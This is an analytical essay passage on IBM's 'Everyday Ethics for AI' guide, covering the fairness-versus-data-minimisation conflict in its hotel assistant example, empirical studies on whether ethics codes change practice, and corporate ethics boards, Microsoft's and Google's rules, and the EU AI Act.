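In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues focus on conflicts between principles. They argue that principles become more useful once people state these conflicts openly, such as when better services need more data but protecting privacy means using less.

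Later defenders of principles mostly claim less for them than the companies did. Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), concedes that principles are a poor starting point for deriving design rules but argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI development. Her view is close to Pribić's hope of changing habits.

The media scholar Luke Munn is less patient with AI principles. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, he complains that most of the 80 or more lists are vague and often lack any means of enforcement. He would prefer narrower work on accountability, accuracy and auditing, and attention to the systems of oppression into which people deploy AI. Björn Lundgren replied to Munn with *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023). They disagree partly about what guidelines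 are for. A text without sanctions will not stop a company determined to ignore it, but it may help a team that wants to behave well and is unsure how.

IBM's 2026 explainer describes the principles of the Belmont Report as foundational but insufficient on their own, because they were written with human research subjects in mind, long before generative AI or agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. The guide has a similar gap, because it prompts teams to consider whether their AI will make decisions by itself, but not what they should do differently if it will.

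### More data or less: the conflict in the hotel

In the hotel example, fairness and data rights conflict in the way that Whittlestone and colleagues describe for principles generally. To reduce bias, IBM has the team train the model further on "a bigger, more diverse set of data". Boinodiris (2019), summarising the guide for Forbes, wrote that the team "must" do this. Under *User data rights*, however, IBM asks how the team can create the best experience with "the minimum amount of required user data".

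Suppose the assistant often misunderstands guests with a particular accent. The team has one recording from each of 5,000 guests, 100 of whom have the accent. The assistant fails on 20 of those 100, so the true failure rate is probably between 12% and 28%. To halve that range, the team needs about 400 such recordings in total. Finding the other 300 by recording more guests would take roughly 15,000 more people. The team could instead seek out 300 speakers with the accent, but it would then have to ask guests about their origins or guess.

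A team that works through the guide should notice that guests are supposed to control the context in which a company uses their data, so permission to store a preference for quiet rooms does not obviously cover training a speech model. It is also unclear whether the hotel could hand over past guests' records at all, since it does not own their data. Under the guide, the team should also investigate where a bias originated before choosing a remedy. Meyer (2019), in *IBM: The Fight Against A.I. Bias Is Never Over*, reported a related point from Rossi that every design choice can introduce bias, "not just training data". The fault might lie in the microphone or the list of commands, in which case the team would need little or no extra data.

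If it does need the data, the guide offers only limited help. It leaves open whether a guest's right to delete data covers what a trained model has already learned from it. Guests who opt out may also differ from those who stay in. If guests with the accent trust the assistant less and delete more of their data, respecting their rights makes the dataset less diverse.

The guide also doesn't set a failure rate at which the team may stop collecting. Morley and colleagues point out that one system can be fairer than another but that it makes no sense to call a system fair in absolute terms, so there is no natural stopping point. The EU Guidelines, in their summary, require a process for acknowledging such a trade-off and evaluating it openly. A team could use the guide's design records for that purpose, though the guide doesn't call for this. The 2022 edition adds a link to a toolkit for exploring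 trade-offs between privacy, accuracy and performance. The toolkit might show that keeping half the recordings raises the failure rate by three points, but the team would still have to decide whether that was too much.

The guide does not name anyone to make that decision. It would probably fall to the hotel's management, which pays for the recordings and the delay, while the guests whom the assistant misunderstands could give their views in an interview and on a feedback form.

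## What the evidence shows about product practice

A practitioner guide can have four effects: people learn about it, they use it in discussion, a team changes a design decision because of it, and users benefit. Each can happen without the next. The hotel team could spend an afternoon discussing the guide's questions without changing the assistant, or it could start deleting recordings sooner without any benefit to guests. Interviews can establish fairly easily whether people know and discuss a guide. Showing that it changed a decision usually requires a comparison with people who did not have it, which researchers have seldom made.

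### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did make such a comparison, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 invented situations, seven of them adapted from developers' questions on an online forum.

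The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation, among either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the code.

In some of the situations, the code had little room to change people's choices. In one, developers could either download company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. The gap was wider in the situation closest to the guide's subjects, which was about collecting user data. Among students and professionals combined, 56% of those who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 42% of those who didn't. In groups of this size, a 14-point gap is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of nearly 30 points. It is also one of the widest gaps among the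 11 situations, so chance could easily have produced it.

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues found no effect but could have missed a modest one. In *Ethics of AI*, a review of 27 studies, Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) cite the experiment as showing that the code has "no impact" on ethical decisions. The data don't support a claim that strong. McNamara and colleagues also mention experiments in other fields. Several of these found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no significant difference.

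The result applies only partly to the IBM guide. Participants read the ACM code once, by themselves, and answered a questionnaire, so the experiment did not test the habit of repeated discussion that Pribić hoped for.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers built software to cheat pollution tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The study did not assign students to know about the scandal, so those who followed the news may simply have been more cautious. Still, this side result suggests that a guide might teach more by using a real disaster than an invented example like IBM's hotel.

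### What practitioners do with guides

The guide most similar to IBM's is Google's People + AI Guidebook, which also gives designers advice and invented examples, such as a running app and a plant identification app. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners, mostly designers and product managers, from 23 product teams in 14 organisations. They asked each to describe a recent case in which they had used the guidebook in their work, and collected worksheets and other materials where they could.

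The researchers expected to hear mainly about product design, but participants also often talked about using the guidebook to teach colleagues, write their own internal guidance, get different professions to agree and win support from managers. Design and product managers treated it more as a strategic resource, while individual designers and researchers used it for particular tasks. Participants lacked help at the start of a project, in choosing a problem that AI ought to solve. The IBM guide probably has the same weakness, because it starts with a voice assistant already chosen.

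This is decent evidence that teams can put a practitioner guide to use, but not of how many do, because everyone interviewed had already used the guidebook. Sixteen of the 31 interviewees worked at Google, as did several of the researchers. Two of the researchers had helped develop the guidebook, though they conducted no interviews. No engineers or data scientists took part. Yildirim and colleagues state that they did not try to assess whether guidelines improve products. Google's guidebook has a workshop kit and more technical content than most, so IBM's shorter text may have been used less.

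Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that discussion is the main use. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), a designer ran workshops with a deck of a hundred questions on values and product design to get colleagues from different professions to ask how their product might be unfair. The guide's seventeen questions could serve the same purpose. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) built 22 guidelines into an interactive tool and tried it with 14 staff of one large technology company. In earlier interviews, ten practitioners there had found it hard to picture how well their own systems matched the guidelines, which is a problem for any guide that leaves its criteria to the team.

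IBM's later work deals more directly with design decisions. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), IBM researchers and designers set out six principles for systems that produce text, images or code. They revised the principles after feedback from designers, checked them against commercial products and had two teams use them while designing generative AI applications. That is more testing than anyone has reported for the 2018 guide, although they also judged the usefulness of their own principles. They also argue that explaining why a system did something may matter less when the user only wants a good picture or paragraph, so the guide's advice on explainability may need revising for such products.

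A product may follow a principle without having been influenced by it. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021 for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021). Each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, fairness in ten and human-centred values in three. Because participants chose the topics, the low counts reflect which principles they considered most relevant more than which they neglected.

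One participant explained that research institutions can analyse genomes together without openly sharing their data, because the work runs on separate machines. This protects privacy, but the participant said that each machine handles only part of a genome "[n]ot because it's safer, but because it's more efficient". In other projects, an ethics committee had to approve the use of sensitive data, or a client insisted that the data stay on its own servers. An auditor would find good privacy practice in all these projects and could wrongly credit the principles for it. An auditor could make the same mistake with IBM's hotel team, which would need guests' consent under the GDPR with or without a guide.

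| Study | Participants | What the researchers recorded | Effect it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 63 students and 105 professionals | Choices in 11 invented situations | A changed decision, but a hypothetical one |
| Yildirim and colleagues | 31 users of Google's guidebook | Their accounts of using it | Use in discussion and, by their own account, in design |
| *RAI Guidelines* | 14 staff of one company | Their experience with a tool | Use in a trial |
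| Weisz and colleagues | Two design teams, among other tests | Use of the principles in design work | Design decisions, as the principles' authors report them |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 21 scientists and engineers | Their accounts of their practice | Practice that may have other causes |

None of these studies measured whether users were better off. Checking products directly is feasible and would be a start. Weisz and colleagues cite an older study by Cappel and Huang, who compared 500 companies' websites with 11 common design guidelines and found that the sites followed 5.5 of them on average. Researchers could examine voice assistants in the same way, looking for a "why" function or a control for deleting recordings. To credit the guide with the results, they would also need to know which teams had used it and what their products were like before.

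### Change inside IBM

All Tech Is Human asked Pribić what had changed at IBM because of the guide. Pribić described a growing community of designers, with critiques across teams and advice from IBM's researchers, but named no product that had changed. Pribić also said it had been rewarding to watch designers realise how much responsibility they had, and that people "already doing cool things in the space" were among the first to rally around the guide. The interview is plausible evidence that designers knew and discussed the guide, but early users who already cared about ethics might have made the same decisions without it.

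In September 2021, the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University published a case study of IBM that covers the company's ethics board, training and software toolkits. In the summary that Santa Clara University republished, Brian Green and Daniel Lim write that a central board could not oversee IBM's workforce of more than 345,000, so the company appointed staff in each business unit as ethics "focal points". A separate network of volunteers promotes ethics. The summary lists five toolkits but does not mention "Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence".

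IBM's November 2024 account of the board's first five years describes how reviews work. A focal point first assesses a proposed use of AI, considering its data, its users, where they will use it and whether someone could use it to cause harm. Harder cases go to the board, which can attach conditions. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI ethics in action*, the board also has the authority to enforce its decisions. IBM's account includes training figures, such as more than 600 suppliers trained by the end of 2023, but not the number of proposals the board changed or refused. Its list of milestones runs from an ethics leader in 2015 to an industry alliance in 2023 and omits the guide.

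Nearly all of this evidence comes from IBM or its partners. The Tech Ethics Lab, which IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame, calls the 2021 case study independent. Its publishers were outside IBM, but the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021) presents the case study as a way to encourage other organisations to adopt such practices, and IBM takes part in several of the Forum's projects. In a summary of the case study, also titled *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini (2021) discloses a collaboration with an IBM research team led by Rossi. These sources are reasonable evidence of which committees and courses exist, but weaker evidence of whether they changed anything.

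IBM is franker about the gap between statements and action in its surveys of other companies. *Advancing AI ethics beyond compliance*, by Goehring, Rossi and Zaharchuk, reports that more than half of the companies in a late 2018 survey of 1,250 executives had adopted conduct guidelines, values statements, training or advisory boards for AI. In a second survey, of 1,200 executives in 2021, the IBM Institute for Business Value found that more than half of organisations had publicly endorsed common principles of AI ethics, using the seven requirements of the EU Guidelines, but less than a quarter had put them into operation. Fewer than 20% of executives strongly agreed that their practice matched their principles. Executives have little reason to understate their own ethics, so their admission is fairly credible, although IBM sells services for closing the gap.

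A practitioner tool from outside IBM has a better-documented effect on what IBM designers do than the guide has. According to the Open Data Institute, a British organisation, the IBM design researcher Andrea Barbarin took its course and used its Data Ethics Canvas in exercises with her team. The team then wrote a standard procedure for managing research data. IBM reviewed it at a global level, and other design research teams received it. This account comes from the course provider and concerns research data, not a product, but no comparable account links the guide to a specific team and a resulting procedure.

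### The facial recognition decision

IBM's clearest product decision came in June 2020, during the American protests over the police killing of George Floyd. AIwire's *IBM Halts Facial Recognition Sales* (2020) quotes a letter to five members of Congress in which the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". In *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, Meyer (2020) called the decision the boldest move yet by a large technology company against discriminatory use of the technology.

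Ganapini treats the decision as a sign that IBM is committed to "ethics by design", its method for building values into products. The timing makes this hard to show, because IBM dates its internal playbook for that method to 2021. The ideas may be older than the playbook, but the letter to Congress dealt with police conduct and racial justice. Neither press report mentions the guide.

A less famous decision is closer to the guide's reasoning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. According to a Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the ethics board declined because it concluded that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy. The guide similarly includes a question for teams about how little user data they need. But the board also considered doing without AI altogether,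 and it had the authority to turn the client away. Christina Montgomery, the board's co-chair, who gave this account, did not attribute the decision to any document.

The words "general purpose" also gave IBM some room to interpret its 2020 commitment. In 2023 the company accepted a British government contract for a biometrics platform with facial matching for police and immigration officials, and said this was consistent with the commitment. It is hard for outsiders to determine whether it was, because IBM both made the commitment and decides what it covers.

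### Advice, internal rules and law

The later history of Google's 2018 principles is clearer evidence that a general objective, such as avoiding unfair bias, can stop a product when a committee has the power to apply it. Some of the best-known products Google refused were not on the principles' list of excluded applications. In October 2020 an ethics committee of about 20 people at Google Cloud voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to. Euronews reports that Google expected the market for such systems to reach billions of dollars a year. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination, and it ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could address the problem. Another panel held back new services for reading emotions.

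Google also removed its firmest commitments in February 2025, when it replaced its principles with a version that no longer rules out weapons or surveillance. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The executives who announced it argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Employees who object to a weapons project can no longer point to a published ban, as they could after the protests over Project Maven, though the change does not prove that Google has built a weapon.

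Microsoft went further in turning principles into internal rules. A review panel spent more than two years debating software that imitates a person's voice from a short sample before Microsoft released it in 2021. Microsoft then made customers obtain the speaker's consent and had trained staff approve each purchase, according to Euronews. In June 2022 the company published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for product teams, including an impact assessment. Microsoft said at the same time that it would withdraw features that guessed people's emotions, gender or age from their faces, and it began to make customers apply for access to much of its facial recognition service. It presented these limits as part of applying the Standard. The evidence on IBM's guide shows no such link between the document and a product, although the evidence for Microsoft also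 comes from the company itself.

Internal rules depend on the people who apply them. Fortune (2023) reported that technology companies had cut AI ethics teams while looking for savings, and that Twitter lost its team just before Elon Musk's first mass layoffs. Google disputed a report about its cuts and said it was still investing in such teams. Rights activists told Reuters that company committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits how much they disclose. The refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM became public because the companies' ethics chiefs described them, and those officials did not have to describe the products they allowed.

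The EU Guidelines, by contrast, influenced legislation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, recalls the Guidelines and their seven principles. In 2019 the expert group had named four existing uses of AI that raised critical concerns: identifying and tracking people, systems that hide that they are AI, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The Act bans many forms of social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Much else shaped the law, including years of lobbying and the release of ChatGPT midway through the negotiations.

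The law has also been slow to take effect. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the Guidelines, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for these uses. Google's committee had refused a lending system in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act.

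The web version of IBM's guide only advises disclosing that a system is AI. Microsoft's Standard requires the company's own teams to disclose it, and a manager can enforce that. The AI Act, whose timetable applied this duty from August 2026, lets authorities fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large firm, whichever is higher). A hotel that hid the fact that its assistant was AI could ignore IBM's guide without penalty, would be outside Microsoft's rules unless it bought from Microsoft, and could expose the provider to a penalty under the Act.

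Most of the guide's advice has no such counterpart in the Act. A hotel assistant that recommends restaurants is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the Act would not require the assistant to explain its suggestions or its designers to interview guests. Data protection law would still govern the recordings, but the team and the hotel would largely decide whether to make the assistant understand every accent equally well.
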